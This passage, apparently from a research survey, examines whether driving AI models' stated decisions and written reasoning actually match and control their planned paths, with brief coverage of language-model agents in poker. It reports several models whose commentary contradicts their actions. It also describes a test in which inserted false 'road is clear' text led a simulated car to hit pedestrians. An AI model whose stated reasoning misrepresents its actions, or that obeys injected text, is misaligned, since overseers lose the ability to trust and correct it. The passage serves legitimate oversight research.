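A single speed word for five seconds can't describe a car that slows, waits and pulls away again, so Zheng and colleagues tried dividing the five seconds into shorter pieces and giving each its own speed word.

| Time covered by each speed word | Possible sequences | Sequences in the training data | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 | 4 | 1.76 bits |
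| 2.5 s | 16 | 14 | 2.87 bits |
| 1.25 s | 256 | 122 | 4.45 bits |
| 1 s | 1,024 | 221 | 5.10 bits |

Finer labels gave more accurate paths when the labels came from the recording. This advantage disappeared when the model had to choose the labels itself, because the model made more mistakes choosing among 221 sequences than among four words. Increasing the model from 4 to 9 billion parameters hardly helped. Zheng and colleagues settled on one label for the whole five seconds.

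They chose this length for driving accuracy, but an overseer may prefer a different one. A remote operator who sees only a single "decelerate" learns little about whether the car will wait at the crosswalk or roll over it slowly. They also ran the experiment before reinforcement learning, which might make finer labels easier to predict.

Zheng and colleagues also compared short labels with written reasoning. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the position error after five seconds was 3.62 meters with labels and 3.93 meters with free text. In a model with 9 billion, the errors were 3.49 and 3.52 meters, so labels had almost no advantage. When the researchers supplied correct text or correct labels, the largest model did slightly better with the text. Short labels may therefore not improve accuracy in larger models.

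Intent labels are also faster to generate than written explanations. The carmaker XPeng's driving model, *XCoT-VLA* (2026), outputs two to six intent words, such as "right turn prepare", "decelerate" and "hazard yield". XPeng estimates that generating six of them takes at most 66 milliseconds on an H100, a data-center chip, while an 80-token explanation takes up to 307 milliseconds. A car that plans twelve times a second has only 83 milliseconds for each plan.

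### Paths for decisions the driver did not take

To make the executor depend on the label, Zhang and colleagues add paths for the decisions the driver didn't make, which recordings lack. For each frame, a program identifies the driver's decision from the next three seconds, then creates a path for each of the other three decisions. The same scene therefore appears with several labels, each with its own correct path. An executor that ignored the label would output the same path for every label and could match only one of the correct paths.

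The program keeps the recorded route and changes only the speed. The invented paths for a car that starts at 8 meters per second would be as follows.

| Decision | Speed after 3 seconds | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s | about 10 m |
| Slow | 5.6 m/s | 19.8 m |
| Keep | 8 m/s | 24 m |
| Accelerate | 9.5 m/s | 26.6 m |

Each path falls clearly on the correct side of the read-back thresholds, which are 0.5 meters per second for "stop" and a change of 1 meter per second for "slow" and "accelerate". The rule also extracts a target value, which is the stopping distance for "stop" and the final speed for the other three labels.

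Many of these paths would be dangerous, so the program checks each against the recorded movements of other road users and discards those that collide. It also discards decisions that break a traffic rule, such as maintaining speed toward a nearby red light. Of 422,141 invented paths, 334,315 remained. Including the driver's own decision, frames had an average of 2.67 permitted decisions, but 22.5% of frames had only one. For those frames, the executor trains on a single label and path, as in ordinary imitation learning.

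The check is rough because other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and the program doesn't test whether the car stays on the road. A vision-language model that reviewed a sample accepted only 52% of the decisions the program had permitted, so either the program is too lenient or the reviewer is too strict.

### The lookup and the three losses

Commit2Drive's decider outputs a decision d and a target value θ, for example "stop within 16 meters". A lookup table holds 64 learned numbers for each of the four decisions, written E[d]. A small network, ψ, adds an adjustment for the target value and the car's current speed, v₀:

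z = E[d] + ψ(d, θ, v₀)

A second small network turns z into a nominal speed profile, ŵ, of six speeds for the next three seconds. The executor then combines z, ŵ and the current speed with its own view of the scene to produce the path. Because z contains nothing from the language model's internal state except the decision and its target value, the decider can't pass on much else by this route. It can pass on slightly more than a person reads, because the written label rounds the target to the nearest 1 meter per second or 2 meters.

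Three losses train the lookup and the executor. Let ā be the correct path for the decision, a the path that the executor outputs, and w(a) the speeds along that path. Let ρ be how far, in meters per second, a speed profile lies inside the decision's thresholds; ρ is negative if the profile lies outside them. Let Θ(a) be the target value read back from the path.

grounding loss = |ŵ − w(ā)|

semantic loss = max(0, 0.3 − ρ(ŵ))

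execution loss = 3 × |a − ā| + max(0, 0.3 − ρ(w(a))) + |Θ(a) − θ|

The grounding loss pulls the nominal profile toward the speeds of the correct path. The semantic loss requires that profile to match the stated decision by a margin of at least 0.3 meters per second. The execution loss applies to the path, which must be close to the correct one, match the decision and reach the target value. Suppose the car is driving at 8 meters per second and the decision is "slow", which requires a final speed below 7. If the planned path ends at 7.2, it exceeds the limit by 0.2, and adding the 0.3 margin makes the decision term of the execution loss 0.5. If it ends at 6.5, it is below the limit by more than the margin, so that term is zero.

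Training averages these losses over all permitted decisions for the scene. The decider learns first, from the recorded decisions, with a penalty for giving probability to decisions outside the permitted set. It then stays fixed while the lookup and executor learn. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the decider, but not the executor, according to how well the car completes its routes.

### What the training achieved

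On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its plan on 1.8% of frames. MindDrive's gap was 83.5% on 219 routes and 80.1% on the same ten, so using the same routes changes the comparison little. However, ten routes and 1,769 frames are a small sample of traffic. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap before the final stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage does not change the executor.

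The remaining 1.8% of mismatches arose because all plans were measured over 2.5 seconds, which is as far ahead as one of the compared models plans. Commit2Drive's labels are defined over three seconds, and over that period none of the 1,769 frames had a mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues also reran the planner with the label forced to each of the four decisions in turn. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced label on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The paths for two different decisions ended 8.38 meters apart on average, so the label changed the motion substantially.

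To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one at a time.

| Version | Say-do gap | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.0% | 76.5 |
| Without the three losses | 8.0% | 75.6 |
| Without the lookup (the decision is only an index) | 15.0% | 75.2 |
| Without invented paths | 25.0% | 73.6 |

The invented paths mattered most. Without them, the label still matched the plan on 75% of frames, but the path followed all four forced labels on only 32.4% of frames. In this version, the scene often led to both the label and a matching path, and the executor had learned little about other labels. An auditor who looked only at the say-do gap would therefore overestimate how much control the label had.

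Commit2Drive's executor also follows bad labels. Its planned paths collided with recorded traffic 0.50% of the time when it was given the recorded driver's decisions, and 1.31% of the time when it was given decisions from an earlier version of the decider. For an executor trained without the invented paths, which follows labels less closely, the figures were 1.08% and 1.16%. That executor may sometimes have corrected the decider's mistakes, although it comes from a single training run.

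The permitted set offers less protection during driving than in training. The program that builds it for training uses the recorded future, which isn't available to a moving car. On the road, apart from the red-light rule, the set excludes only decisions that make no sense at the current speed, so it can still include "accelerate" when a pedestrian is ahead. A separate hand-written rule can issue "stop" when a collision is near. In one test, the executor carried out all but three of the 7,375 decisions that hand-written rules issued. Its overall driving score was slightly lower with the rules, at 51.57 instead of 53.09, so an executor can follow rules reliably even when they don't improve its driving.

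The training losses encourage agreement between the plan and the label, but nothing enforces it while the car is driving. A program could apply the read-back rule to every plan and reject mismatches, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use such a check in their results.

### A model that follows instructions but not its own commentary

Simulated alternative futures help only if training pairs them with the right words. *SimLingo* (2025) introduced Action Dreaming, a training task meant to align language with action by teaching the model to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the task pairs each simulated future with an external instruction. SimLingo also writes a commentary on its own driving, but the task did not pair the simulated futures with that commentary.

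Zhang and colleagues found that SimLingo followed instructions to stop, go slower or go faster on 94% to nearly 100% of frames. When they replaced its commentary with one that stated a different decision, its path matched the new commentary on only 32%. Removing the commentary changed the planned decision on 13.9% of frames, while rerunning the model with its usual internal randomness changed it on 7.3%. So the commentary had some influence, but much less than an instruction. Instructing SimLingo to stop is therefore more reliable than editing its commentary, which will often have no effect.

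Commit2Drive passes its own decisions and those from outside through the same lookup, so training on alternative decisions also trains the executor to follow the decider.

### Why a consistent plan can differ from the motion

Commit2Drive's labels almost always match its plans, but on 52.4% of frames they differ from the motion the car carries out. This mismatch, called the say-exec gap, is 80.2% for MindDrive on the same ten routes. Corrected for how often each label occurs, Commit2Drive's gap is 0.82, where 1 is chance, so its labels predict the next few seconds of driving only a little better than chance.

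Because the car replans at every step, its motion can fail to match a label even when every plan matches its own label. Suppose the car is driving at 8 meters per second when the decider outputs "slow", and it plans to reach 5.6 in three seconds. After half a second its speed is 7.6. The decider then outputs "keep", and the car holds 7.6 for the remaining 2.5 seconds. Both plans matched their labels, but the car slowed by only 0.4 meters per second over the three seconds, so its motion is classified as "keep" and the first label counts as a mismatch.

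A car can also keep postponing an action. The read-back rule for "stop" depends only on the speed at the end of the plan, so a plan that brakes at the last moment still counts as "stop". If the car follows the first part of that plan and then makes another like it, it may keep stating "stop" without braking. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which all seven of MindDrive's candidate paths brake only in the last half second. Commit2Drive's training examples make this less likely because the speed in them changes steadily from the start.

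The next table compares the three models that output an explicit speed decision. The figures for MindDrive and SimLingo cover nearly all of the benchmark's 220 routes, but the gaps for Commit2Drive cover only ten.

| Model | Say-do gap | Say-exec gap | Forced label followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5% | 69.6% | 27–30% |
| SimLingo | 49.3% | 21.0% | 32% on average |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% | at least 99% |

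SimLingo's commentary contradicts its plan on about half of frames, yet it matches the executed motion far better than Commit2Drive's labels do. This pattern is strongest when the car is stopped, moving slowly or approaching a reason to stop. In those frames, its commentary on whether to yield differs from the plan 52.0% of the time but from the motion only 12.4%. SimLingo's commentary would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know whether the car is about to move, while Commit2Drive's label would help an operator more in changing what the car plans. SimLingo also drives better, scoring 85.07 to Commit2Drive's 78.50, although it learned from different data.

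ORION, another model in the comparison, has intent labels only for whether it will yield. Its say-do gap is 23.8% before the correction for frequencies and 0.97 after it, so the labels are almost unrelated to its plans. Its say-exec gap is 65.7%.

Zhang and colleagues leave the say-exec gap to future work. Their losses compare a label with the plan made at the same moment and do not discourage the decider from changing the label at the next step. A deliberation cost like the one researchers use with options might help, but it could also delay a necessary change from "keep" to "stop".

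### Does the action follow the label, or the label the action?

A reward for consistency between the label and the plan doesn't by itself determine which of them changes. If the label is "yield" but the plan has the agent going first, a model can earn the reward by changing the plan or by changing the label to "assert". Either change gives the overseer an accurate forecast of the plan, but only changing the plan teaches the executor to obey the label.

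*Alpamayo-R1* leaves both possibilities open. A program extracts the intended behavior from the model's written reasoning and compares it with the planned path. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't find a clear decision in the text. The consistency score was 0.62 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.53 when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, and rose to 0.85 when NVIDIA added the consistency reward. With both rewards, the path's average error was 1.92 meters, down from 2.12 before reinforcement learning. Close encounters with other road users rose slightly, from 5.8% with the reasoning reward alone to 6.2% with both, and fell to 3.7% only after NVIDIA added a safety reward.

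These rewards form a single score for the whole answer, so training can adjust the text, the path or both. Another model grades the text against a reference explanation, and a further reward keeps the path close to the recorded one. If text and path both move closer to the recording, they will agree more often even if neither causes the other. During reinforcement learning the model also writes its path as tokens, but in the car a separate decoder generates the path from the model's internal state, so the agreement learned on tokens has to carry over to the decoder's paths.

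DriveMA scores the label and the path separately, and its consistency reward adjusts only the probabilities of the path. This favors changing the path to match the label. When Zheng and colleagues used one score for the whole answer, disagreement between the two could also change the label. Even with separate scores, the same network produces both outputs, so adjusting the path can affect later labels. The label reward counteracts this by keeping labels close to the recorded ones. In the earlier test with recorded labels, DriveMA's paths responded to correct labels, but the test didn't include operator-chosen labels that conflict with what the driver did in that scene.

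Freezing the executor can prevent the action from changing, but only if the executor is separate from the parts being trained. *XCoT-VLA* proposes an optional reinforcement learning stage that trains the decider while freezing the attention layers and the part that computes the path. However, the decider's trainable layers also process the camera images, which the executor can still access, so training could change the motion without changing the label. XPeng hasn't measured the effects of this stage. In its main results, the intent words are associated with more accurate paths, with the average error along the road falling from 1.65 to 1.32 meters, but those results don't include a test with forced labels.

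Among these designs, Commit2Drive comes closest to showing that an agent does what its label says. Its decider is frozen while the executor learns, so the labels can't shift to fit the plans. The invented paths train the executor to choose different motions in the same scene depending on the label. The forced-label test confirms that it learned to do so, at least for planned speed in a simulator. The executor is frozen when reinforcement learning later changes the decider, so the label "slow" keeps its effect on the plan.

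Labels toward other parties would be harder to train this way. For "yield toward the van", a program could slow the recorded car until the van crosses first. For "assert toward the van", it would have to speed the car up while the recorded van keeps coming. Many of those paths would end in a collision and drop out of the training data, although the van's driver might have braked in real life. The executor would then have few examples of asserting in scenes where who goes first depends on how the other driver responds.

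## Testing whether stated decisions predict and cause driving behavior

Most driving models state their decisions in sentences, and few are trained, as Commit2Drive is, to tie each label to a plan. Researchers have tested these other models by comparing their statements with their motion, by editing a statement and having the model plan again, and by retraining a model without statements. The results sometimes conflict even for the same model, partly because the researchers measure different things.

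### Correcting agreement for chance

Cars keep a steady speed most of the time, which makes raw agreement between label and motion look better than it is. Suppose the label is "keep speed" in 80% of decisions and "slow" in the rest, and the same is true of the motion. Two unrelated records with these frequencies would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of decisions. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

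κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If label and motion agree in 90% of decisions, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In this example, the car slows in 20% of all decisions, and in 5% of all decisions it slows under the label "keep speed". A quarter of slowdowns therefore come without warning, which is hard to infer from the 90% agreement rate.

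The frequency-corrected gap that Zhang and colleagues report equals 1 − κ. The gap is 0.97 for the yield labels of ORION, one of the models they compared, so κ is 0.03.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) found much closer agreement for ORION. It tested ORION and two NVIDIA models in a driving simulator, in scenes with a single hazard such as a pedestrian or a stopped car. At speeds of 2 to 4 meters per second, ORION's text called for acceleration in 1,429 measurements and for slowing in 224. The commanded motion matched the text in 1,357 and 181 of these, respectively. That is 93% agreement, compared with 74% expected by chance, so κ is about 0.73. Both studies' figures may be right, because *VLADriveBench* scored statements about speed, while the other study scored statements about yielding in different scenes.

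Lenient scoring can also inflate agreement. "Maintain speed" may mean holding the present speed or pulling away from a near standstill, so Nguyen and colleagues translate both text and motion into sets of plausible actions and count any overlap as a match. But at such low speeds, Alpamayo-R1 commanded a steady speed in all 2,417 measurements, whether the decision in its text was to speed up or slow down. The overlap rule counted some of these cases as matches even though the text did not help predict the motion.

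Long stops also distort the figures. At ten measurements a second, a ten-second stop at a red light contributes 100 measurements, five times as many as two seconds of driving. Nguyen and colleagues therefore average the measurements within each meter of road first, so that a meter where the car stopped for a long time counts no more than any other.

None of these corrections can show that a statement affects the motion. For that, researchers have to change the statement.

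### Editing a model's own reasoning

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had the model compute a new path from the edited version, keeping the images and random seed the same. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset, with three random seeds for each scene or event.

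They made five kinds of edit. One deleted the text, and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. One swapped in the decision sentence from another scene. Another had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. The last used a fixed template to negate the decision, so that "stop" for a pedestrian became a statement that the path was clear and the car should proceed.

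A model may react to new wording even if the meaning is unchanged. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

Path change is the average distance between matching points of the old and new paths. If a rewrite moves the path by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is the difference, 0.6 meters. To show how large each effect is, the table gives it as a percentage of how far the path moved when the model's cameras were blanked.

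| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blanking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

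Removing the text changed the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the stated decision did. For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision had the larger effect, and swaps, negations and rewrites had similar effects. Even so, the strongest edit moved its path by only 19.46% of the blanking effect, or 0.64 meters on average. Rewrites changed Alpamayo-R1's path, but swaps and negations hardly did. All three should have changed the path if it followed the stated decision, so the model may have been responding to something particular about the rewritten sentences.

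The percentages don't measure how well a model follows its text. Blanking the cameras hides the road and all traffic, and a changed decision need not have an equally large effect. In Commit2Drive's training paths, a car at 8 meters per second covers 4.2 meters less in three seconds under "slow" than under "keep". A model that followed its text perfectly would move the end of its path by that much, however large its blanking effect was. The average also doesn't show how the effect varies across scenes. A model that followed its text fully in a fifth of scenes and not at all in the rest could get the same figure as one that followed it slightly in every scene.

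### Matching without obeying, and the reverse

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited statements matched the paths. For every scene in which a model's text committed the car to going left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 | 89% |
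| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 | 46% |

ORION stated a definite decision too rarely to be included. AutoVLA's stated decisions predicted its paths well, but changing a decision had little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changed decisions, but its own stated decisions predicted its paths no better than chance.

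A simple model shows how this can happen. Let y be the sideways position of the path's end in meters, with left positive. Let s be +1 if the scene requires going left and −1 if it requires going right, and let m be +1 if the text is "left" and −1 if it is "right".

y = 5s + m

Changing the text from "right" to "left" always moves the end of the path two meters to the left, but the scene alone determines which side the path ends on. If the text is unrelated to the scene, it matches the path half the time. Now suppose that the path depends only on the scene (y = 5s) and the text always copies the scene (m = s). The text then always matches the path, but editing the text doesn't change the path.

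AutoVLA may be close to the second case. It receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction such as "turn left" could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left.

Agreement between statement and path is therefore not enough to establish a causal link. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, prove that agreement is necessary if the causal link is defined strictly. Their definition requires the path to depend on the scene only through the stated reasoning, so replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn regardless of what the cameras show. Statement and path always agree in a model that meets this definition.

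Almost no practical driving model meets this definition, since the executor usually receives the scene as well as the stated decision. With this bypass, the statement can have some influence even when the images outweigh it, as in the first equation. A poor match between statement and behavior therefore rules out complete control but not partial influence.

Training can also improve the path without improving the text. Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often produced more accurate paths even where a human annotator found its text unchanged or worse.

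### Does the endpoint show which way the car nudged?

Many of Alpamayo's sideways decisions are nudges, small shifts within the lane to pass a stopped truck or a barricade. The side on which a path ends is a poor test of a nudge because the road may bend. Alpamayo's paths last 6.4 seconds. At 10 meters per second the car covers 64 meters, and on a bend with a radius of 500 meters it ends up about

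64² / (2 × 500) ≈ 4.1 meters

to one side of its starting direction. If it nudges one meter to the right on a left-hand bend, it still ends 3.1 meters to the left, and the endpoint test counts a correct statement as a contradiction. With as many left-hand as right-hand bends, a model that carried out every nudge could score about 50%.

Bends probably don't explain the whole result. If the nudges lasted to the end of the path, the "left" paths should end further left than the "right" ones on average, despite the bends. But the median endpoints of the two groups differed by only 0.01 meters for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 meters for Alpamayo-R1. However, the endpoint also wouldn't show a nudge if the car passed a truck and returned to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds. AutoVLA's two groups ended 7.06 meters apart on DriveLM. This suggests that many of its statements were about full turns,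 for which the endpoint is a good test. The table above may therefore partly compare AutoVLA's turns with the Alpamayo models' nudges.

Yu and colleagues judged Alpamayo-1.5's paths against the lanes on the map. They collected 150 statements and discarded 50 that cited false facts, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. Human annotators found that the path carried out the stated maneuver in 74 of the remaining 100 cases. These cases include easier decisions, such as following the car ahead, so the 74% figure doesn't measure how often Alpamayo-1.5 nudges to the correct side.

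Yu and colleagues also measured how much the map helps language models find mismatches between the statement and the path. They scored four models with F1, which combines the share of real mismatches found with the share of reported mismatches that were real. The scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 when the models received only the statement and the raw path, and from 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lane.

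Results for Alpamayo-R1 disagree even more. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) reports that the model's paths matched its statements in 100% of nudges. The paper gives rules for checking stops, slowdowns and turns but none for nudges, so it is unclear what a path had to do to pass. Because one rule gives 49% and another gives 100%, an auditor still doesn't know how reliably the model nudges in the direction it states.

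### Text that conflicts with the images

Editing a model's text can create a situation that didn't occur in training. During training, a sentence about a stopped truck comes with images of a stopped truck. After an edit, the text may contradict the images, and the path may change because that combination is unfamiliar. The paraphrase control doesn't rule this out, since a paraphrase still fits the images.

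Nguyen and colleagues found that ORION's path depended on the text it was given but not on what the text meant. They took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. On average, this shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 meters. The same text with its words shuffled shortened it by 0.429 meters, and repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 meters. When the researchers wrote a text that called for acceleration, ORION braked. A test that measures only how far the path moves, and not in which direction, can't distinguish this behavior from following the text's instructions.

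Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction the text implied. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 meters, text about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 meters, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. These small differences added up during driving. After 5.9 seconds of false reports about a car ahead, the vehicle was 20.1 meters behind where it would otherwise have been.

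The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Without the text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. False text was therefore most dangerous when the obstacle was hard to see. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound, because Alpamayo learned from real images and may have seen the simulator's images less well.

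In *CausalDriveBench*, the same model's text had no effect on its planned path. The test used a real scene in which the car accelerates through a green light, and inserted five conflicting rationales, including ones for emergency braking, a left turn and a right turn. The path stayed the same, even with both the camera images and the car's past motion hidden. But this was a single scene, and a technical fault that kept the inserted text from reaching the path decoder would have produced the same result.

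The KAIST result lies between these two. It is probably the best guide to Alpamayo-1.5's usual behavior because it comes from 349 real events in the format the model was built for. By that measure, the text has some influence, but much less than the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images instead of the text, which avoided a conflict between the two. They erased an object given as the reason in the model's text, such as a stopped truck, and the model then generated new reasoning and a new path. They did this in 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new text never treated the erased object as present, but the new path didn't always follow the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same.

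### Driving without reasoning or cameras

Retraining a model without its reasoning shows whether the reasoning contributes to good driving. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built about 50,000 training samples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample with access to the path the human driver took. The researchers then trained versions of one model with different inputs and compared each version's three-second plans with the recorded driving.

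| Version | Planning score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 2.45% |
| No record of the car's past path | 82.82 | 5.09% |
| No past path or current motion | 57.70 | 5.27% |
| No past path, current motion or route | 54.56 | 6.58% |

The model's score barely changed without the reasoning, or without both the reasoning and the camera input. It collapsed only when the model lost the data on the car's own movement. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan.

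The blind model's score also suggests a weakness in the test. A car usually continues much as before over three seconds, so its past motion is enough for a good score in most scenes. A model could ignore every pedestrian who steps into the road and still score almost as well. The comparison therefore can't rule out that reasoning helps in the rare scenes where the car has to change what it is doing.

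Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They replaced the decision at the end of a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene. A plan that followed the wrong decision should have departed from the recorded driving, but the score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This experiment edits a fixed model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking such an edit.

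Song and colleagues also made the model's text disagree with its planned path. They mirrored the car's past path, so that a drift from the left became a drift from the right, without changing the images. The text still correctly justified a left turn, for example, while the planned path went right. All the outputs they inspected by hand contained such a contradiction. In this model, the text depends on the camera images and the planned path depends on the past motion. Text and path normally agree because the images and the motion record describe the same drive. An overseer could see them agree for months without learning that a faulty speed sensor would make them disagree.

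In the replacement experiment, the decision stated in the written reasoning had almost no effect on the score, which measuring the model's attention would not have revealed. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation inside the network. In the final layer, the written reasoning received a substantial 19% of the path's attention, compared with 27% for the motion and route data and 2% for the images.

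### Correct answers and unchanged paths

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models that understand a scene also drive accordingly. Its 7,285 questions are yes/no or four-option multiple choice. They cover objects that currently cause the car's motion, objects that would affect it if they behaved differently, and irrelevant objects. At a green light, for example, these could be the light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk who would affect the car by stepping out, and a car parked on the shoulder. The benchmark also contains 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light.

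The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in ordinary path planning was −0.1. The model with the most accurate paths, UniDrive-VLA, ranked seventh on the questions.

Thirteen models are too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that language and planning are statistically decoupled. With a sample this small, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether any one model's answers guide the path it plans. A model could follow its own answers perfectly and still plan badly because the answers were wrong.

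The altered scenes give more direct evidence. When a question described a change that should have altered the car's behavior, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and SimLingo's in 80.4%. Yet SimLingo followed nearly every instruction to stop or change speed when Zhang and colleagues tested it. It may obey "stop" but ignore a described reason to stop, such as "if the light were red," because the description is not an instruction and the cameras still show a green light.

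### When the path changes and the text doesn't

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded scenes, changing only the random seed. The written reasoning differed between runs in 88 scenes. An overseer who reads one explanation therefore sees only one of several the model might have given for the same images.

They then searched each text for keywords and compared the stated action with the path. When the stated action was to stop, the path ended below 0.5 meters per second in 62.1% of cases. When it was to slow down, the path slowed enough in 69.0% of cases. In 50 of the 78 mismatches, the car kept going despite a stated decision to stop or slow down, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

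The headline result, an average consistency of 48.3%, is harder to interpret. It is lower than the rate for any of the four actions the paper reports separately. The paper also classes 53.3% of the 300 runs, about 160, as having low consistency, but it reports only 78 mismatches. The other low scores may come from texts in which the program found no action it could check.

In a further test, they blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of their area.

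| What changed | Share of 265 runs |
|---|---|
| Text and path | 83.4% |
| Path only | 14.3% |
| Text only | 1.9% |
| Neither | 0.4% |

Mayumu and colleagues call the first result faithful and the second a silent failure, but the evidence doesn't fully support either name. The text often changes between runs with identical images, so text and path may have changed together by coincidence. A path can also shift by half a meter while "slow down for the car ahead" remains an accurate description, so the silent cases are worrying only if the car stopped doing what the text described.

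### From sentences to fixed labels

Nearly all of these results concern sentences, so their numbers don't transfer directly to fixed labels. A sentence affects a model through its length and wording as well as its meaning, as ORION's response to "depicts" shows. Researchers also have to interpret the sentence as well as the path, whereas with a fixed label they only have to interpret the path. Manalu and colleagues used a language model to sort statements by direction, and any mistake it made would appear as a contradiction by the driving model. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this risk by taking a majority vote of three language models, which agreed closely with human readings (κ above 0.94 on 200 samples).

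The causal test is also simpler with a fixed list of labels. A tester can force every label in every scene, as Zhang and colleagues did with Commit2Drive, and doesn't need paraphrases because each label can be written only one way. The tester still needs to rerun the model with its original label to measure how much the path varies by chance. Some forced labels will conflict with the images unless training has already paired the same scene with several labels.

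Silent changes need a different definition because labels are deliberately coarse. The label "slow" should stay the same when a path moves by half a meter. A change counts as a failure only if the new path would be labeled differently but the stated label stays the same.

Foutter and colleagues trained a model that comes closer to using intent labels. It writes a description of the scene and a justification, then picks a speed decision such as "yield" and a steering decision such as "lane keeping" from fixed lists. During reinforcement learning, a second model rewarded it when each step fitted the one before and the path fitted both the decision and the justification. On images edited to show rare events, its behavior was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model's. That test changed the images, so it doesn't show whether an operator could redirect the car by changing "lane keeping" to "turn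 right".

The bypass is the problem most likely to carry over to intent labels. An executor that receives the scene can ignore a one-word label as easily as a paragraph, and MindDrive ignored its fixed speed commands. A label's influence may also depend on the scene, as with Alpamayo-1.5. If so, changing "assert" to "yield" would have the most effect when a pedestrian is hard to see, which is when an operator most needs it. A mistaken "assert" would also do the most harm in those scenes. Forcing labels only in scenes with obvious obstacles would miss both effects.

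## Stated decisions and actions in language-model agents

An auditor has to translate a driving model's path into a label before comparing it with the model's words, and the translation can be wrong. A language-model agent acts by writing, typically a move in a game or a command that another program runs. Its action is already close to a label and may appear one line below the stated decision. Researchers' findings range from near-perfect agreement between the decision and the action to a contradiction in every scenario tested. Much of this variation comes from what they asked the model to state and whether the statement and the action were in the same response.

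### Reading a decision from a tag

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. Each model played 200 hands, with four copies at the table given different instructions. One copy had to think step by step, write "DECISION:" followed by "fold", "check", "call" or "raise", and then output its move in a format the simulator could execute.

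Wang measured the say-do gap between the stated decision and the move in two ways. One program read the decision from the tag, and another searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match as the decision.

| Model | Gap, from phrases | Responses with a usable phrase | Gap, from tag | Responses with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
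| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

Players consider several moves before choosing one, so a response may mention calling and then prefer raising. The phrase search often picked the wrong move in such responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so there was almost nothing to search.

The comparison is cleanest for Flash-Lite. Judging by the margins of error, Haiku's 0.7% comes from about 1,900 decisions and its 26.4% from about 200, so the two figures probably cover different runs.

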